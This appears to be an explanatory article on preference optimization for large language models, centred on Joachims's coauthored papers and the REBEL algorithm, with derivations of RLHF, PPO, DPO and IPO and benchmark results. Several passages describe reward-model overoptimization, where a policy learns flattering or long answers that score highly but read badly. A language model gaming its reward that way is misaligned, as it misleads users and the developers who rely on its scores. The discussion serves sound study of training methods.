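# Thorsten Joachims's research on preference optimization for large language models

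## Joachims's papers and the methods they build on

Thorsten Joachims studies how machines can learn from what people choose and do. When he won the ACM SIGKDD Innovation Award, *SIGKDD Explorations* interviewed him and listed him as a professor of computer science and information science at Cornell University and an Amazon Scholar. Much of his earlier work concerned search engines. People rarely rate search results, but they click on some and skip others, and Joachims developed ways to infer reliable preferences from those clicks and learn better rankings from them. Clicks are hard to interpret because the first result gets clicked partly for being first. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) defines position bias as the share of users who look at a given position, and cites eye-tracking and swap experiments, some of them by Joachims, as ways to measure it.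 In 2009 he coauthored early work on dueling bandits, which learn from choices between two options.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the payoff only of the option it picked. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner shows a person two options and finds out which one the person prefers, without seeing a payoff for either. This suits tasks such as writing, where results are easier to compare than to score. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, observe that the usual way of training a language model on human preferences fits the description of a dueling bandit problem, since the model writes two responses and a person picks one.

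A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and so assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy. Preference optimization shifts its probabilities towards responses that people prefer.

### The papers

Five papers with Joachims among the authors bear on the subject.

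- *Policy-Gradient Training of Language Models for Ranking* (2023) came out in October 2023 and was on the NeurIPS programme that year, with Joachims last of five authors. It trains a language model to rank documents by sampling whole rankings and reinforcing the good ones, an approach that Singh and Joachims had earlier used for ranking models in general.
- Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replaced the usual reinforcement learning step with a regression on differences in reward. They posted the paper in April 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. Joachims is seventh of ten authors and Wen Sun is last.
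- Tucker and colleagues presented CoRLL, an algorithm that learns from users' edits, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Joachims is last of four.
- Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, used records of past clicks to choose better prompts for a model that itself stays unchanged. The preprint dates from April 2025, and Joachims is again last of four.
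- Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, selected training prompts of middling difficulty. They posted it on 1 October 2025 and it went on to ICLR 2026. Joachims is fourth of seven.

The order of names is weak evidence of how much Joachims contributed. Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the daily work first and the senior researcher who supervised them last. Occasionally authors explain part of the order, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did in a footnote to *Direct Preference Optimization* saying that equal contributors appear with the more junior ones earlier. By the usual convention, Joachims probably supervised CoRLL and the work on logged clicks, while Sun probably supervised REBEL. Joachims's place on REBEL, seventh of ten, is almost no guide to his role. He could have shaped the central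 idea or commented on a draft.

CoRLL extends a model of learning that Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed in *Coactive Learning*, using search engines as the example. The paper on logged clicks tries to fix weaknesses in a method that Swaminathan and Joachims published in 2015. REBEL's theory, by contrast, generalizes the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method on which co-author J. Andrew Bagnell had published in 2003. So it would be a mistake to call REBEL "Joachims's algorithm", even though it is the best known of the five.

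### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

REBEL and CoRLL both start from a problem formulated in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe in three steps.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers take a network already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as well-written answers or summaries. The resulting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the starting point for everything that follows and the reference for measuring later changes.

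**Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt $x$, and a person says which is better. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume that every response has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

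If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the gap. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it as a classifier by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response, and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters.

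*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), lists two familiar cases in which the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. First, people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and no set of scores can reproduce that. Second, people differ from each other. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, the fitted model will give both kinds the same reward, as though everyone were indifferent. Unlike standard RLHF, dueling-bandit theory handles circular preferences by looking for a "von Neumann winner" instead of the highest reward. A von Neumann winner is a policy with an expected win rate of at least 50% against any other.

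**Reward maximization.** The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to write responses with high rewards, and charges it for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a recent treatment of the mathematics, still states the problem in this form.

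The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and does so reliably only for text like its training data. If the policy is optimized too hard against the reward model, it finds odd responses that score well but read badly. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the reward model's score typically keeps rising as the policy moves away from the reference, while true quality rises at first and then falls. The penalty also keeps the policy from converging on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

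### PPO and its four models

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly, because the model generates a response by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling step. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. The simplest method, REINFORCE, samples a response, scores it, and raises the response's log-probability in proportion to the score. Its updates are very noisy.

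Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which became the standard choice, adds two devices. One is a value network, or critic, a second trained model that predicts how much reward to expect. The update then depends on how far a response beats the prediction (its "advantage"), so a response that scores 7 where the critic expected 8 becomes less likely, not more. The other device is clipping, which is meant to keep each update small. In the simplified form that Gao and colleagues use in the REBEL paper, PPO chooses new parameters $\theta$ to maximize

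$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\left[\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)};\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right) r(x,y)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\theta_t}$ is the policy before the update and, in practice, the advantage takes the place of $r$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a response whose probability has already risen by 20% contributes nothing further.

Gao and colleagues argue that clipping switches off the gradient for individual responses but does not guarantee that the new policy as a whole stays near the old one. It also discards samples and applies the same band to every response, even when a larger change would be harmless. They add that PPO's results notoriously depend on small implementation details, and they find it odd that a method from continuous control, where small networks learn from scratch, should be the default for models with billions of pretrained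 parameters. Gao and colleagues are proposing a rival method, but Raheja and Pochhi, who compare many methods without promoting one of their own, also call PPO unstable and demanding to tune.

A PPO training step needs four large networks in memory: the policy, which generates responses; the reward model, which scores them; the reference policy, which is used to compute the KL penalty; and the critic, which supplies the baseline. If each has 7 billion parameters at two bytes apiece, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes. The policy and the critic are also being trained, so each needs more memory for its gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

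### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses a piece of algebra that REBEL and CoRLL both reuse.

Start with the penalized objective, for one prompt and any reward function $r$. Its best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

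In words: take the reference probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and divide by $Z(x)$, the partition function, so that they add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now substitute this for $r$ in the objective. The reference terms cancel, which leaves

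$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but nobody can compute $Z(x)$ because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

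DPO gets round this by using the formula backwards. The expression for $r$ gives the reward in terms of a policy, and the Bradley–Terry model only ever asks for the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it drops out. Write $\ell_\pi(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a policy $\pi$ to the reference. Then

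$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi^*}(y_w) - \ell_{\pi^*}(y_l)\big]$$

For example, suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their log-ratios to the reference are 0.380 and −0.620. These differ by 1, which equals the difference in reward, so we can recover that difference without computing $Z$.

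What remains is to put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

This is a classification loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimize. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent that can be written as a log-ratio, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

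### What a fixed dataset costs

DPO needs two networks instead of PPO's four and trains only one of them, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

A drawback of DPO is that the policy learns only from pairs collected beforehand, often from a different model. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected one by 5. The gap grows by 3 and the loss falls, yet both responses are now less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that no annotator compared. The KL penalty helps less here than in RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi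 note that DPO enforces it only at the ideal solution, not during training, which makes overfitting easier. For instance, if a pair has just one label, the loss on it keeps shrinking as the gap grows without limit.

Theory puts the difficulty in terms of coverage, the degree to which the data give probability to the responses that a better policy would produce. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that generated the data. Global coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

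$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right] \le C$$

for every prompt and every policy $\pi$. Partial coverage asks this only of the optimal policy. The survey credits Song and colleagues with a proof that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while methods such as PPO, which sample fresh responses as they train, need only partial coverage. Taken literally, global coverage is hopeless for language. A policy that always gives the same response $y$ makes the left side equal to $1/\mu(y\mid x)$, so every one of those $10^{450}$ responses would need a probability of at least $1/C$.

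This does not settle the matter in PPO's favour, because PPO still has part of the coverage problem. The reward model that scores its fresh responses was trained on a fixed set of comparisons and may be wrong about text unlike anything in that set. Still, a policy that samples its own responses at least gets a score for its new mistakes, and the survey connects the theorem with experiments in which PPO outperformed DPO when the preference data lacked variety.

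The DPO loss doesn't require old data either. Tucker and colleagues apply it to a stream of new preferences, one for each response that a user has just edited. Gao and colleagues keep the reward model and fresh samples but drop PPO's critic and clipping. They reuse DPO's log-ratio algebra, replacing the fixed reference policy with the policy from the previous round.

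## How REBEL works and what its theory guarantees

REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward based RL", trains a policy in rounds. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$. Each round has three steps.

1. For each prompt $x$ in a batch, sample one response $y$ from $\pi_t$ and a second response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$.
2. Score both responses with the reward function $r$.
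3. Fit a new policy by least squares, so that the change in its log-probabilities matches the difference between the two scores.

The new policy then generates responses for the next round. In most experiments, Gao and colleagues used $\pi_t$ as the base distribution $\mu$, so the current policy generated both responses. The base distribution can also be a fixed dataset, such as the human-written answers from supervised fine-tuning, in which case REBEL trains on a mixture of existing and newly generated text.

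The least-squares problem in the third step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y,y')} \left( \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] \right)^2$$

The first bracket measures how far the new policy has shifted towards $y$ and away from $y'$. The step size $\eta$ sets how large a shift each point of reward should produce. If $y$ scores 2 points more than $y'$ and $\eta = 1$, the log-ratio of $y$ should end up 2 higher than that of $y'$. The loss penalizes shifts larger than this target as well as smaller ones.

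This target comes from the algebra behind DPO. In each round, the ideal new policy maximizes expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. That is the RLHF objective with $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\beta = 1/\eta$, so the solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t(x)$$

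As in DPO, the term with $Z_t(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so subtracting the equation for $y'$ from the equation for $y$ removes it. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a similar method that Wu and colleagues developed at the same time. That method doesn't use pairs and has to treat the partition function as a constant.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\eta = 1$. The ideal new policy's probability for each response is the old probability times $e^{r}$, divided by the sum of these products, 3.137.

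| Response | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × $e^{r}$ | New probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

If C and A are the sampled pair, their log-ratios differ by 0.857 − (−0.143) = 1, and their rewards also differ by 1, so the regression error is zero. It is also zero for the other pairs. The average reward has risen from 0.9 to about 1.38.

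A second round from the new policy gives probabilities of 0.248, 0.020 and 0.732. After five rounds, C has a probability of 0.98. Each policy stays fairly close to the one before it, but nothing so far keeps the policy near its starting point, as the fixed reference does in RLHF and DPO. In their summarization runs, Gao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to 0.05 times the log-ratio of $\pi_t$ to the initial policy $\pi_0$. With exact fits, the policy would stop changing only when every response had the same penalized reward. This condition defines the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 0.05$, so REBEL and RLHF would reach the same policy.

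Gao and colleagues argue that if $\pi_0$ were the reference in every round, the policy could move around inside a ball centred on $\pi_0$ without steadily improving, which would make convergence hard to prove.

### Reward gaps instead of labels

DPO can also train on fresh samples. In the iterative version that Gao and colleagues built as a baseline, the current policy generates two responses and the reward model picks the winner. The DPO loss, again with $\pi_t$ as the reference, then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. This baseline differs from REBEL mainly in that it uses only the sign of the reward gap.

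If one pair of responses has a reward gap of 0.01 and another has a gap of 5, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 50.2% of the time in the first pair and 99.3% in the second under the Bradley–Terry model. Iterative DPO gives both pairs the same label and, at the start of a round, the same weight, while REBEL's target for the second pair is 500 times as large as its target for the first.

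The extra information is only as accurate as the reward model, which has to predict correctly how much better a response is as well as which one is better. The scale of the rewards also matters. Doubling every reward leaves DPO's labels unchanged but doubles REBEL's targets, just as doubling $\eta$ would. REBEL also needs a reward model, which the original DPO doesn't. It uses less memory than PPO because it trains only the policy and has no critic.

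Before REBEL, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) had already put a squared loss on log-ratios in identity preference optimization (IPO), which they introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to stop DPO from overfitting. If every label on a pair agrees, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. Labels often agree by chance. When 80% of people prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because its reward models underfit, which keeps the gaps finite.

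IPO sets a finite target directly. With $\ell_\pi(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of a policy to the reference, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is 5 for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true gap and weakens it on pairs with a large one. REBEL also has a finite target, but it uses the reward model to set a different one for each pair, while IPO can work from labels alone.

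### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

If the regression were exact for every possible pair, each round would produce the ideal policy in the formula above. Repeating that update is a case of mirror descent, an optimization method that limits the size of each step, measured here by KL divergence. The average reward then never falls from one round to the next, bounded rewards keep each step bounded, and the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. But the exact update requires setting each response's probability separately, and a language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters.

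The natural policy gradient adapts the idea to such models. Ordinary gradient ascent limits how far the parameters move, which is a poor guide to how far the policy moves, since some parameters affect its behaviour much more than others. The natural policy gradient measures the step by an approximation to the KL divergence, using the Fisher information matrix $F_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, F_t^{\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\; r(x,y)\big]$$

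The expectation is the REINFORCE gradient, and $F_t^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse of the matrix $F_t$, rescales it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $F_t$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store.

Gao and colleagues derive this method from REBEL. They replace the change in log-probability with its linear approximation, $\nabla\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_t)$, which turns REBEL's loss into an ordinary linear regression. Solving that regression once is a Gauss–Newton step, and its smallest solution is a natural policy gradient update that uses advantages in place of raw rewards. REBEL generalizes the older method in this sense. In practice, they minimize the original loss with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, and never build the matrix.

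### The second response as a baseline

REINFORCE becomes less noisy if one subtracts a baseline from each reward. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for a version called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It samples $k$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

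With rewards of 2, 4 and 9, the baseline for the best response is 3, so its weight is +6. The responses with rewards of 2 and 4 get weights of −4.5 and −1.5.

In REBEL, each response in a pair is the baseline for the other. At the start of a round the policy hasn't changed yet, so both log-ratios are zero. If $\mu = \pi_t$, the gradient of REBEL's loss is then RLOO's gradient with $k = 2$, up to a constant factor. With a single plain gradient step per batch, the two methods would be the same. They differ because REBEL makes several passes over each batch (four in the summarization runs), and the gradient from a pair shrinks as the difference between its log-ratios approaches the target.

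Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage over RLOO to rescaling by the Fisher matrix. But that rescaling appears in the Gauss–Newton solution, and they trained with AdamW, so the derivation can't establish that rescaling causes the advantage in practice.

### The case against clipping

REBEL drops PPO's clipping as well as its critic. Gao and colleagues object to clipping's fixed band, and an example shows why. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping allows a response's probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives a KL divergence of 0.020 if the other responses shrink in proportion. A tenfold increase in a rare response's probability, from 0.0001 to 0.001, gives a divergence of only 0.0014, but clipping removes the incentive to go beyond a 20% increase. A KL penalty would allow the rare response to grow. Clipping also doesn't stop a probability from moving further once it has left the band,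 because updates for other responses change the same parameters.

Evidence from Ahmadian and colleagues partly supports this case. Turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to PPO's learning in their runs. PPO also reached higher rewards when they relied less on the critic's predictions to reduce noise. They attribute this to the pretrained model, which already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step and so has steadier gradients than a network learning from scratch.

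But they also found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. If so, it can't be wasting many samples, and the policy was changing slowly without much help from it. Clipping seems to complicate RLHF needlessly without doing serious harm.

### Theorem 1

The mirror descent argument requires a perfect fit on every possible response. Gao and colleagues say that earlier analyses, including *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), relied on the same condition, which they consider far beyond what supervised learning can achieve. Their own theorem requires a good fit only on average, over the kind of pairs the policy trains on.

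Suppose that in every round the expected squared error of the regression is at most $\varepsilon$, for fresh prompts with $y$ from $\pi_t$ and $y'$ from $\mu$. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy to compare with. Then, for a suitable $\eta$, at least one policy $\hat\pi$ among the $T$ that REBEL produces satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\hat\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}\right), \qquad C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

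The left side is the regret, the reward lost by using $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under $\mu$, and $O$ hides constants. The first term comes from stopping after $T$ rounds. It shrinks more slowly than the $1/T$ of exact mirror descent because the fits contain errors. The second term arises because the regression is accurate on responses from $\pi_t$ and $\mu$, while the comparison concerns responses from $\pi^*$. A mistake on a response that $\pi^*$ gives ten times as often as $\mu$ can count ten times as much.

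Gao and colleagues call this a reduction from reinforcement learning to supervised learning. Supervised learning fits a model to known targets, whereas in reinforcement learning the correct response isn't given and the training data change as the policy changes. By Theorem 1, if REBEL's regressions are solved well at every iteration, the method produces a policy that competes with every policy that $\mu$ covers. Gao and colleagues state that the bound matches the strongest known results of this type.

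### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$ being small. Gao and colleagues argue that it can be, because the functions available to the regression correspond one-to-one with the available policies, and transformers can represent very many policies. In a simple case, where log-probabilities and rewards are both linear in $d$ features, they show that $\varepsilon$ is typically proportional to $d$ divided by the number of training pairs. They also plot the regression loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model during training and call it relatively low, given that most rewards lay between −10 and 10.

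Flexibility means that a good fit exists, but gradient descent may not find it from a limited batch. The plot would also be more persuasive if it showed the error of a policy that never changed. That error equals the average squared reward gap, which may be small if the two samples are usually alike. In one experiment, the regression had no chance of fitting well. Gao and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 with $\eta$ set to 1,000,000 in the first of three rounds, so a reward gap of 0.01 gives a target of 10,000 for the difference in log-ratios. The loss still determines which way and how hard the policy is pushed, but the policy will never reach that target, so Theorem 1 doesn't explain the results of that run.

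The number of rounds matters too. The proof gives the full bound as

$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}} + \sqrt{10\,C\varepsilon}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $A$ is a limit on the advantages that the fitted policies imply. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 1,037, and the first term doesn't fall below $A$ until about 4,150 rounds. Since $A$ is roughly the largest regret possible, the bound is empty before then. This is partly because the proof starts from a policy that makes all responses equally likely. The same algebra works with the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\pi_0$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$. If that divergence is 30, which is more realistic for a fine-tuned model, 120 rounds are enough.

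Coverage is a harder problem for long text because the probability ratios of successive tokens multiply. If $\pi^*$ gives each token of some response just 1.1 times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, then $C$ is at least 13,780 after 100 tokens, and keeping the second term below 1 would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.00001. The theorem also allows comparison with a less ambitious $\pi^*$, such as one that draws five responses from $\mu$ and returns the one with the highest reward. This policy cannot give any response more than five times its probability under $\mu$, so $C$ is at most 5, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the second term is about 0.7. The guarantee is therefore useful when $\pi^*$ is a moderate improvement on $\mu$, but close to useless when it writes very differently.

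The theorem also doesn't identify which policy is good. Gao and colleagues bound the average regret over all rounds, so at least one policy must do as well as the average, but it may not be the last one. This matters little in practice, since a developer can save several versions and score each on new prompts.

A larger limitation is that regret is defined by the reward function REBEL receives. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers, a policy with low regret will produce them. Better optimization can even make the answers worse for people, as in the overoptimization that Raheja and Pochhi describe. Theorem 1 also assumes a fixed reward, while the penalized reward in the summarization runs changes whenever the policy does.

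### Circular preferences

To handle circular preferences, Gao and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that one response beats another. They sample a third response $y''$ from the current policy and use a new regression target:

$$2P(y \succ y''\mid x) - 2P(y' \succ y''\mid x)$$

On average, this rewards each response for how often it beats the current policy, so the reward changes from round to round. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the policy nearly always gives A, then C earns the most. Once C becomes common, B earns the most. The goal is a von Neumann winner, which in this example gives each response a probability of one third.

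Gao and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as Theorem 1 for a policy that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and answers as that round's policy would. The bound limits how much any opponent could gain against this policy. Because the opponent can be any policy, $\mu$ has to cover every policy instead of a single comparator. DPO needs the same global coverage, which cannot realistically be met for language. Gao and colleagues conjecture that this requirement is unavoidable without a reward function.

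## How REBEL and later methods performed

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL mainly on summarization, using the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, which includes human-written summaries and human comparisons between summaries. They trained open research models from the Pythia family in three sizes, each with a reward model of the same size. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones on 600 posts. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. A dagger marks a figure copied from another group's paper.

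| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6† |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | 77.9† |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

At the two smaller sizes, REBEL beat PPO by about 3 points, roughly twice the standard deviation between seeds. At 6.9 billion parameters, its lead was only half a point and its standard deviation was 1.74, so REBEL, PPO and RLOO were tied. The copied figures also come from other people's code and training runs, so even a larger gap would be hard to interpret.

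REBEL moved a little further from the fine-tuned model than PPO did, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against PPO's 29.3 for the smallest model and 29.0 against 27.2 for the middle one. Part of REBEL's lead may simply reflect a weaker constraint on how far it could move.

Iterative DPO is the more informative comparison, because it trains on the same kind of fresh pairs as REBEL and discards only the size of the reward gap. REBEL beat it by 7.9 and 7.1 points, which is good evidence that using the size of the gap helps, at least with these reward models.

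Ordinary DPO's results show a risk of training on a fixed dataset. At 2.8 billion parameters, its summaries got an average reward model score of 2.40, slightly above PPO's 2.37, but its win rate was almost 14 percentage points lower. Its KL divergence was 64.3, more than twice PPO's. This looks like the overoptimization described earlier, although DPO never trained directly against that reward model.

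### Time and memory

Gao and colleagues tested efficiency by timing response generation and policy updates for 2.8-billion-parameter models on A6000 graphics cards, in batches of 512 prompts. REBEL took less time and memory than PPO, which trains a second network, and than RLOO with four samples, which generates twice as many responses. DPO and plain REINFORCE used even less time and memory but had lower win rates. RLOO with two samples and iterative DPO used about as much as REBEL, as expected, since they also generate two responses per prompt.

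So REBEL was cheaper than the methods that matched it on quality. It was never the cheapest method available.

### Chat and images

The first chat experiment compared REBEL with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), an earlier method that also uses a squared loss but treats the partition function as a constant. Both started from the chat model OpenChat-3.5 and used the same reward model. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

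On AlpacaEval, REBEL had a higher length-controlled win rate than APA (17.3% against 14.7%) but a lower raw win rate (12.8% against 14.2%). Gao and colleagues say that REBEL outperformed APA on AlpacaEval, which is true only of the length-controlled rate. REBEL also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.06 against 7.43), a set of 80 open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten.

The second experiment produced the paper's most striking scores. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues generated five responses to every prompt in a dataset and paired the response the reward model rated highest with the lowest-rated one. DPO and the first round of REBEL used the same pairs for training.

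| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from fresh preference pairs rather than REBEL's loss. Gao and colleagues report that DPO reaches about 28% on the length-controlled rate when trained on the dataset's original preference pairs. Replacing those with fresh pairs raised it to 44.9%, and replacing DPO's loss with REBEL's added another 3.4 points. On the other two measures, the first round of REBEL scores nearly the same as DPO.

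The first round also used the enormous step size mentioned earlier, which makes the regression targets unreachable. The experiment therefore compares DPO with updates weighted by the reward gap and isn't a clean test of regression.

Later rounds had mixed results. In the second round, the AlpacaEval score rose, but the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, fell by 4 points, and the MT-Bench and TruthfulQA scores also fell slightly. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Another possibility is that the policy was learning to produce responses the reward model scores highly, and that AlpacaEval's judge agrees with the reward model more than Arena Hard's does.

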